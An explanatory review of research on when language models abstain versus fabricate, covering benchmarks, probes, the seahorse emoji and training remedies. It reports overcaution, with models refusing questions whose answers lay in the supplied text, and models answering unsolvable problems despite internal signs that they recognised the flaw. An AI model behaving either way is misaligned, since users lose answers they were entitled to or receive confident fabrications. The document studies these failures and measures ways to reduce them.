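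Reasoning training made models worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models from which they were made. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that this training targets. The reasoning models often invented the missing context, and sometimes they expressed doubt in the chain of thought but still gave a definite answer. Letting them reason for longer raised their accuracy on answerable questions but generally lowered abstention further.

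The open Tülu 3 models offer evidence about the cause because their makers published a version from each stage of training. Overall, the later stages improved abstention, except when context was missing, but the last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, made it worse. This is consistent with the idea that rewarding right answers teaches a model to guess, though one family of models isn't enough to establish a general rule. All the models in the test date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

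### Signs of an unsolvable problem inside the model

A model might answer an impossible question because it doesn't notice the flaw, or notice the flaw and answer anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tried to find out which, using competition mathematics problems that someone had altered to make them unsolvable. The alterations included deleting a key number, making a condition unrealistic and removing the question itself. One altered problem asks for the value of

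[(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)]

without saying what the operation ⊗ does. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to answer "I don't know", with a reason, if a problem was unsolvable. The table gives the percentage of unsolvable problems on which each model abstained, both for these problems and for a second set of simpler word problems. The last two columns give the average number of tokens per answer on the competition problems.

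| Model | Competition problems | Word problems | Tokens, unsolvable | Tokens, solvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 | 30.7 | 5,088 | 3,446 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 | 47.7 | 4,878 | 3,169 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0 | 49.7 | 3,820 | 2,671 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 80.0 | 4,411 | 4,245 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 | 82.3 | 3,713 | 3,768 |

Four of the five models abstained on fewer than half of the competition problems, even when explicitly invited to abstain. In some failures, the model supplied the missing information itself. One problem about buying an appliance didn't state the shipping charge, so a model assumed $9.99 and calculated an exact saving. In other failures, the model reached the 10,000-token limit without answering, often after remarking several times that information was missing. These responses resemble the cycles of self-correction in the larger Gemma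 models.

Larger models abstained more often here, unlike in *AbstentionBench*. The two results are consistent if noticing a flaw in a mathematics problem takes mathematical skill, which larger models have more of. *AbstentionBench* found the same link on school mathematics, but its overall result averaged those questions with many other kinds.

To test whether the models had recognised the flaw, Liu and colleagues interrupted failed answers at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases that had run to the limit, the model abstained at one or more of these points. They also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and many of the explanations were correct. These explanations are weak evidence that the models had already recognised the flaw, because the request told them there was one.

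The strongest evidence comes from the models' internal states. The researchers trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to tell solvable from unsolvable problems using only these states. They used 2,000 pairs of problems for training and tested the probe on others. Its accuracy rose as the models reasoned, and ended above 80% for most of them. The states therefore contained information about solvability that the final answers often did not reflect.

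"Err knowingly" is still too strong. Once a model has written "the problem doesn't define ⊗", its later states will reflect those words, and a probe may detect nothing more than that. The probe may also have learned typical traces of the alterations, since all the problems came from the same dataset. But for reliability it hardly matters whether the sign is in the states or already in the text, because the model had it available either way and still answered. When interrupted, the models wrote "I don't know" less confidently in the failures than in the successful abstentions; the tendency to abstain was present but too weak to prevent an answer.

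### How often current models guess

The most up-to-date figures concern facts that a model doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched a benchmark called AA-Omniscience in November 2025. Its original version had 6,000 expert-level questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, leaves out questions that had become too easy. The company defines a model's hallucination rate as

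wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

This formula covers only the questions the model didn't answer correctly, and gives the share of them that the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining or answering in part. In the example of the 100 questions, the model that abstains has a rate of 0% and the one that guesses has a rate of 100%.

The leading models differ widely. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, published by Artificial Analysis in November 2026, gave GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59% at maximum effort. Claude Opus 5.5 was at 50% in late October. The lowest rate on the current leaderboard is 4%, shared by Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% at high effort in October. More effort may therefore lead to more guessing, as it did in *AbstentionBench*, but a single pair of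 figures is weak evidence.

A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes third with 8%, and a program that always abstained would get the best possible rate, 0%. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly. These figures imply that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, so when it doesn't know the answer, it still guesses more often than it abstains. Gemini 4 Argon has a net score of at most 64, so with its rate of 4% it can't have answered much more than 65% correctly. It may still be the better choice for users who can't check the answers, while those who can may prefer Claude Fable 5.2.

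Net scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark began, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero. A few days later, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, and only four of 40 models had a positive score. The leading score is now 67, on a harder set of questions, so the improvement is real. But knowledge and restraint don't always improve together. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding* describes GPT-5.5 as more knowledgeable than its peers but less likely to decline questions it can't answer.

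Developers' own figures can look very different. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2%. The same revision lowered the figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate. Neither Astra figure is comparable with the 59% for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, because the questions differ and the rates may be percentages of different totals. For example, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest is wrong on only about 12% of all questions.

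### The seahorse emoji

In September 2025, many people noticed that chatbots behaved strangely when asked for the seahorse emoji. There is no such emoji in Unicode, the standard that defines the characters computers can display. The chatbots often said that there was one, wrote a fish or a horse, corrected themselves and tried again, sometimes many times over. Theia Vogel, an AI researcher, investigated the behaviour in a blog post called *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*

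Language models answer as if a seahorse emoji exists, though the proposal for one was rejected in 2018. duncan.dev's *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* (2025) quotes two possible explanations from Vogel's post. The training text may say the emoji exists, because many people believe it does, or models may infer it from the many other sea animals that have one. Unlike a birthday, which follows no pattern, the missing seahorse is an exception to a strong pattern.

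After saying yes, the model has to produce the emoji. Vogel used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to its internal state after each layer and shows which tokens that state resembles. In Spicker's retelling of the analysis, *The Model Has No Seahorse* (2026), the late layers build a state that stands for "seahorse" plus "emoji". Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025) quotes Brian Huang's explanation of why this normally works. To write "hello", a model has to build a state similar to the output vector for "hello". The output layer multiplies the state by every token's vector, and the best match gets the highest logit. For an existing emoji, a state that combines the animal with "emoji" lands close to the right vector.

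A simplified example shows what happens when the right vector is missing. Suppose the state has only three components, for "sea", "horse" and "emoji", with values of 2.5, 1.5 and 3. Each token's vector has a 1 for every component that applies to it and a 0 for the others. The last column adds an imaginary seahorse emoji.

| Token | Vector | Logit | Probability | With a seahorse emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
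| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 5.5 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 4.5 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 4 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Seahorse emoji | (1, 1, 1) | 7 | – | 0.74 |

If the imaginary emoji were available, it would be by far the most likely token. Without it, the fish is the most likely, with a fairly high probability, because softmax compares tokens only with each other. Even a poor match can get a high probability if the other tokens match worse.

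Once the fish is part of the text, attention combines it with the request for a seahorse, which makes a correction like "wait, that's a fish" likely. But the model still treats the seahorse emoji as real after the correction, so it builds the same state again and the output layer returns another substitute. Spicker describes how the growing text pushes the model away from each wrong emoji in turn until it settles into a cycle or stops trying other emojis.

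Futurism linked ChatGPT's behaviour to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. That may contribute to the initial "yes", but it doesn't explain why the model then produces a fish. Spicker argues instead that the model's knowledge of the world is correct and only its output vocabulary is incomplete, so better factual training wouldn't help. This explains the fish, but not why the model first answers "yes". Six of the eight models in Opper's undated poll, *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, said that the emoji exists, and GPT-4o added that it appears on Android and iOS keyboards. A model that had learned that the emoji doesn't exist could say so in ordinary words and would never need the missing token.

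It is unclear whether the leading models of late 2026 still make this mistake. In March 2026, Spicker described it as typical, but the models he names from Vogel's analysis (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini Pro and Llama 3) belong to earlier generations.

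## Getting a model to say that it does not know

A developer can reduce fabrication by making a model answer less often, but the model may then also withhold answers that it would have got right. Judging a remedy therefore takes two numbers, the fabrications it avoids and the correct answers it loses. Precision combines them. With C right answers and W wrong ones, it is

precision = C / (C + W)

If a model declines a random half of the questions it used to answer, the numbers of correct answers (C) and wrong answers (W) both fall by half, so precision stays the same. Precision rises only if the model declines a larger share of the questions it would have got wrong than of those it would have got right.

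### An instruction and a learned vector

Sastre and Rosá (2026) compared a written instruction against fabrication with a single-vector soft prompt in *Concept Tokens*. They had GPT-5 write 20 paragraphs defining hallucinations and replaced all 102 occurrences of the word with a new token. They then trained only that token's embedding to make the model predict the paragraphs as well as possible. The resulting vector can be used in a sentence like a word.

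They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, most of which require combining facts from Wikipedia articles. The model didn't see the articles. The table gives percentages of all questions, except in the last column.

| System prompt adds | Correct | Fabricated | No answer | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.1 | 28.7 | 46.2 | 46.7 |
| "Do not generate" and the vector | 17.6 | 21.9 | 60.5 | 44.6 |
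| "Do not generate hallucinations" | 15.5 | 19.1 | 65.4 | 44.8 |
| The same words and all 20 paragraphs | 17.5 | 21.6 | 60.9 | 44.8 |
| "Generate" and the vector | 16.5 | 31.2 | 52.3 | 34.6 |

With the short written instruction, the model gave 9.6 fewer fabrications and 9.6 fewer correct answers per 100 questions. With the vector, it gave 6.8 fewer fabrications and 7.5 fewer correct answers. If the model had instead declined questions at random until its fabrication rate fell to 21.9%, it would have kept about 19% of its answers correct, slightly more than the 17.6% it kept with the vector, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The model abstained more often with all three prohibitions, but it was no better at choosing which questions to decline.

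The vector and the 20 paragraphs produced almost the same totals, but often different outcomes on the same question. Sastre and Rosá suggest that the model can't predict well, before it answers, whether it will be right. The vector did capture something about fabrication, since asking for fabrication lowered precision by 12 points, but forbidding fabrication didn't raise precision.

These results show that fabrication can fall by a third without any improvement in judgement, so a lower fabrication rate alone is weak evidence that a remedy works. They don't show that stronger models lack this judgement, because Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024 and its weights were compressed to four bits each. The model declined 46% of the questions before anyone told it to, so it may already have excluded the ones it could most easily recognise as too hard.

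### A price for wrong answers

An instruction not to hallucinate doesn't tell a model how sure it has to be. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating a threshold t in the prompt. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

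p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Guessing has a positive expected score only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty as 2, a misprint that would put the threshold at two thirds.) An answer with a 90% chance of being right then scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points on average. At 75% the average is zero, and at 60% it is −0.6. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on another scale, with 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, so the expected score is p − t.

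The developer of the constellation list could use the threshold to tell the model when to write "unknown", provided the schema allows that value. If a false name does three times as much harm as a right one does good, t should be 0.75. Someone who wants the model's best guess for every entry can use the same model with t set to 0.

A higher score under this rule doesn't always mean better judgement. At t = 0.75, Llama would score −61 points per 100 questions without an instruction (25.1 − 3 × 28.7) and −42 with the short written instruction. At a precision of about 45%, each attempted answer loses points on average, so answering fewer questions raises the score even if the model abstains at random. A program that always abstained would score 0, so a useful model should score above 0.

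### Do models follow the threshold?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the rule on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 using 4,326 factual questions. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough, and all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. These models are about a year old, so newer ones may do better.

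The researchers also asked each question twice and had the model abstain if its two answers disagreed. Without a stated penalty, this reduced errors but also lost right answers, so it would look worse in a ranking by accuracy. With stated penalties, it improved every model's score.

Models can also abstain more because of the prompt's wording. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the two effects by testing the threshold with and without an extra line, "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the percentage of 500 factual questions on which the models abstained. The first row is the average for 12 training checkpoints from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

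| Model | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 | 0.5 with extra line | 0.9 with extra line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 checkpoints | 24 | 19 | 93 | 92 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17 | 14 | 38 | 41 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 19 | 63 | 66 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66 | 66 | 79 | 80 |

The extra line affected abstention far more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, adding the line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered average abstention by 0.8 points.

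A flat abstention rate could be correct. A model that gives almost all of its answers less than a 50% chance of being right should decline them at thresholds of both 0.5 and 0.9. One version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at 0.5, and when Moon made it answer everything, it was right on 32% of those 483. But without the extra line, average abstention fell by 5.5 points as the threshold rose, and a model with fixed estimates of its chances should never abstain less at a higher threshold. Moon also told the models the probability that a given answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. The 12 checkpoints still barely responded to the threshold. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did respond, but they didn't apply the same comparison to their own answers.

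Wording also mattered in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which used multiple-choice questions. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and with 13 of them the model abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. A developer who tests only one phrasing could wrongly conclude that a model can't abstain.

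### Applying the threshold outside the model

A program can apply the threshold instead. Moon had each model answer every question, then asked it in a new conversation whether the answer was correct. Moon used questions with known answers to convert the probability the model gave to "correct" into an estimated chance that the answer was right. The program returned an answer only if this estimate exceeded t. The table gives approximate results per 100 questions, based on Moon's averages for the 12 checkpoints.

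| Method | Answered | Right | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 100 | 47 | 53 | 47% |
| Extra line, t = 0.5 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 82% |
| Program, t = 0.5 | 46 | 33 | 13 | 71% |
| Extra line, t = 0.75 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 84% |
| Program, t = 0.75 | 17 | 14 | 3 | 82% |

Unlike Llama on HotpotQA, these models abstained selectively. The few answers they still gave with the extra line were right far more often than their answers overall. But at t = 0.5 the line avoided 52 fabrications and lost 41 right answers, while the program avoided 40 fabrications and lost 14 right answers. The program was clearly better at that threshold, but at t = 0.75 the difference in score was too small to show which was better.

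The program needs suitable questions for calibration. For the figures above, it was calibrated on answers from the same set of questions as the test. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects, it let through 29% of answers at t = 0.75 and scored worse than always abstaining.

### Training with a reward for abstaining

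Training can also make a model's abstentions depend on a stated confidence threshold, but the results so far are mixed. Moon trained OLMo 3 with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3, which it hadn't seen in training. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to over 93%. After training on four thresholds, the model correctly answered more questions at lower thresholds than at higher ones, but the extra sentence still undid the abstention. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues that also failed to make a model behave differently at different thresholds, and proposes a new training method to correct this.

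Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, tell the model in words how cautious to be. Their method, GracefulRL, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and c for abstaining. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule on a different scale, with c as the threshold. During training, each problem ends with one of five sentences. The sentence for c = 0 is "Be very optimistic and always attempt an answer, even if you are unsure", and the one for c = 0.8 is "Be quite careful and avoid guessing."

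Standard reinforcement learning with these rewards can collapse. Early in training, a model fails at most problems, so abstaining earns more reward than trying. As it abstains more, it has fewer attempts to learn from, and each update gets smaller as the probability of trying falls. In one run with c = 0.4, a 1.7-billion-parameter model ended up abstaining on every training problem.

GracefulRL replaces the average reward with

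(1 − c) log P(right) + c log(1 − P(wrong))

The first logarithm falls without limit as the chance of a right answer approaches zero, so the model can't end up always abstaining. Suppose that it solves a problem with probability s whenever it tries, and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The objective is then highest if the model always tries when s is at least c, and otherwise tries in a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − s) of its runs. With c = 0.8 and s = 0.5, it should try 40% of the time. Under the average reward it should never try, so any later improvement would go undetected. In the setting where standard training collapsed, GracefulRL solved 21% of the problems and abstained on 58%.

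On AIME problems, the most cautious sentence lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the share of right answers fell by only 3.1 points. The model avoided about 23 errors for each right answer it lost, compared with about one for the instruction in *Concept Tokens*. Assuming the model attempted nearly every problem under the optimistic sentence, its precision rose from about 21% to 67%.

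Even so, 67% is below the 80% required when c = 0.8. With at most 17.8% right and 8.9% wrong, the model would earn a reward of at most 0.76 on average on these problems, while always abstaining would earn 0.80. The training made the model much more selective, but it remained somewhat overconfident on hard problems.

Some of the caution carried over to other subjects. *AbstentionBench* includes unanswerable questions on medicine and history, among other subjects. Its F1 score for abstention combines the share of unanswerable questions a model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified. The model's score rose from 0.472 with the sentence for c = 0.2 to 0.677 with the one for c = 0.8. A standard instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 0.590, though a judge model assessed its answers, while the researchers checked their own model's answers for an exact "I don't know".

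Rewarding caution doesn't always reduce the number of right answers. In the game Minesweeper, where revealing a mine ends the game, Arora and colleagues gave a model half the full reward if it avoided mines but didn't finish the board. The model lost 6% of its games and won 77.4%. When trained without this partial reward, it lost 17% and won 67.4%. The researchers suggest that learning to play safely led the model to positions that were easier to win from. They haven't tested the method on coding agents or other long tasks.

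### Training on one unanswerable question

GracefulRL took up to 1,500 training steps on thousands of problems. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) used ten steps on a single problem, which is to find the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the problem omits the initial rate.

The method distils a written instruction, as the training of a steering token does, but it changes the model's weights. The instruction is to answer a question if the given information is enough to answer it, and to abstain otherwise. At each training step, the model writes 32 answers without the instruction in its prompt. Training then moves its token probabilities towards those that the original model gives with the instruction in its prompt. Nobody has to supply the right answer or label the question as unanswerable.

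Li and Gu tested three Qwen3 reasoning models on 744 questions about mathematics, history and science. The table gives the percentage of answerable questions each model got right and the percentage of unanswerable ones on which it abstained.

| Model | Method | Answerable: right | Unanswerable: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Original | 84.7 | 53.5 |
| | Written instruction | 82.6 | 69.6 |
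| | One training example | 83.8 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 90.6 | 47.0 |
| | Written instruction | 90.3 | 74.8 |
| | One training example | 87.1 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 92.1 | 47.8 |
| | Written instruction | 90.0 | 78.7 |
| | One training example | 89.1 | 85.9 |

The written instruction alone worked well, and for the smallest model it worked better than training. For Qwen3-4B, the instruction raised abstention by 28 points with almost no loss of correct answers. Training added another 11 points but lost about three points on answerable questions. The share of answerable questions that the model declined rose from 0.6% to 3.2%.

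The two larger trained models abstained more than the instructed ones, which is surprising because distillation normally only copies an instruction's effect. A likely reason is that every update came from a question on which abstaining was right, so training pushed the models further toward abstaining than the instruction does on average. The extra refusals of answerable questions fit this explanation.

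The choice of example matters a lot. When Li and Gu put the missing rate back into the payphone problem, training on it did not make the model abstain more often. They also tried six other unanswerable problems on Qwen3-4B, chosen by a score meant to predict how useful each would be. Overall accuracy ranged from 66.7%, no better than the original model, to 83.9%. The payphone problem reached 86.6%, although it ranked 541st of 599 by the same score. So one example can be enough, but nobody has a dependable way to pick it in advance. The unanswerable questions in the test were all flawed in themselves, so the results don't show whether the method helps with ordinary facts that a model doesn't know.

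### Stopping the reasoning early

In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a program that checks the chain of thought for remarks that information is missing. They collected 102 phrases, such as "impossible to determine", that are typical of reasoning about unanswerable mathematics problems. Every 250 tokens, the program divides the number of these phrases so far by the number of tokens. If the result is above a limit, the program stops the model before it can answer anyway, and the developer can return "I don't know" or ask the user for the missing detail.

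The program calculates the limit from answerable questions alone. It records the highest value reached in each of n chains of thought, sorts these values from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable rate of false stops. With 99 chains and α = 5%, this is the 95th value. A new chain of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the limit. This guarantee doesn't cover questions of a different kind, so the researchers set the limit using school mathematics questions and also tested it on other collections. The table gives average percentages for 12 models.

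| Test | Unanswerable: abstained by default | Unanswerable: told to answer only if confident | Unanswerable: stopped | Answerable: stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 6.8 | 5.4 | 70.9 | 5.4 |
| UMWP | 9.0 | 10.1 | 48.7 | 5.5 |
| MiP | 1.1 | 0.5 | 73.4 | 3.2 |
| MMLU mathematics | 0.5 | 12.2 | 75.3 | 2.6 |

The last column gives an upper limit on the right answers lost, since a model would have got some of those questions wrong anyway. The program caught fewer cases in UMWP because many answers there ended before the first check at 250 tokens. Stopping the models also saved 41% to 70% of the tokens they would have used on unanswerable questions.

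Telling the models to answer only if confident hardly helped, whereas Li and Gu's instruction worked well. The two studies' figures for prompting aren't comparable, because they used different models, questions and ways of recognising an abstention. The original Qwen3 models in Li and Gu's test already abstained on about half of the unanswerable questions, while the default abstention rates here are below 10%.

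Xie and colleagues also tested the kind of probe that Liu and colleagues had trained on internal states. With Qwen3-14B on the MMLU questions, the probe stopped 95% of the unanswerable questions but also 41% of the answerable ones. The phrase counter stopped 86% of the unanswerable questions and 6% of the answerable ones. The probe did well on questions like those used to calibrate it, so its signal seems to depend more on the type of question than the phrase counter's does. The phrase counter needs only the text, so it can work with a closed model if the provider shows the chain of thought, but it can't catch a model that invents the missing number without comment.

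### Facts missing from a supplied text

A model has an easier task when it only has to check whether a text contains the answer. In a second experiment, Eliav gave five models an invented reference work about fictional solar systems, guilds and creatures, in versions from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens long. Some questions asked for a fact in the text, some asked for a fact that wasn't there, and some gave a false value and asked whether it was right.

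In 5,760 answers, the models never invented a fact that was missing from the text. This is weaker evidence than 5,760 separate questions would provide, because the answers came from 120 questions, each repeated across models and text formats. A model that refused every question would also never invent a fact. But the models weren't doing that with texts of up to 64,000 tokens, where they answered 98% to 100% of the questions about facts that were present.

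Refusals also became a problem in longer texts. The next table shows how often the models declined to say whether a stated value was right, even though the text contained the correct value.

| Model | 2,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 70% | 90% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 32% | 22% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen 27B | 1% | 13% | 36% | – |
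| Qwen 35B | 4% | 9% | 15% | – |

The two Claude models had the highest refusal rates, 79% and 90%, each at the greatest length tested for that model. The models agreed with the false value at most 8.3% of the time under any condition. Failure to find the fact can't explain all the refusals, because Claude Haiku could still answer nearly every direct question at 64,000 tokens.

The refusals also extended to direct questions whose answers were in the text. When the longest text was formatted in markdown, Claude Sonnet 5 missed a third of the facts in it, and about three quarters of those misses were the reply "insufficient information". When the same text was in plain format, the model found 87% of the facts.

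The uniform wording of these replies suggests that the prompt offered the phrase as a permitted answer. If so, this option may have encouraged refusals on the other questions too, much like Moon's "I abstain" line. The absence of fabrication would then show that models can avoid inventing facts when they have an approved way to decline, but not how they behave without one.
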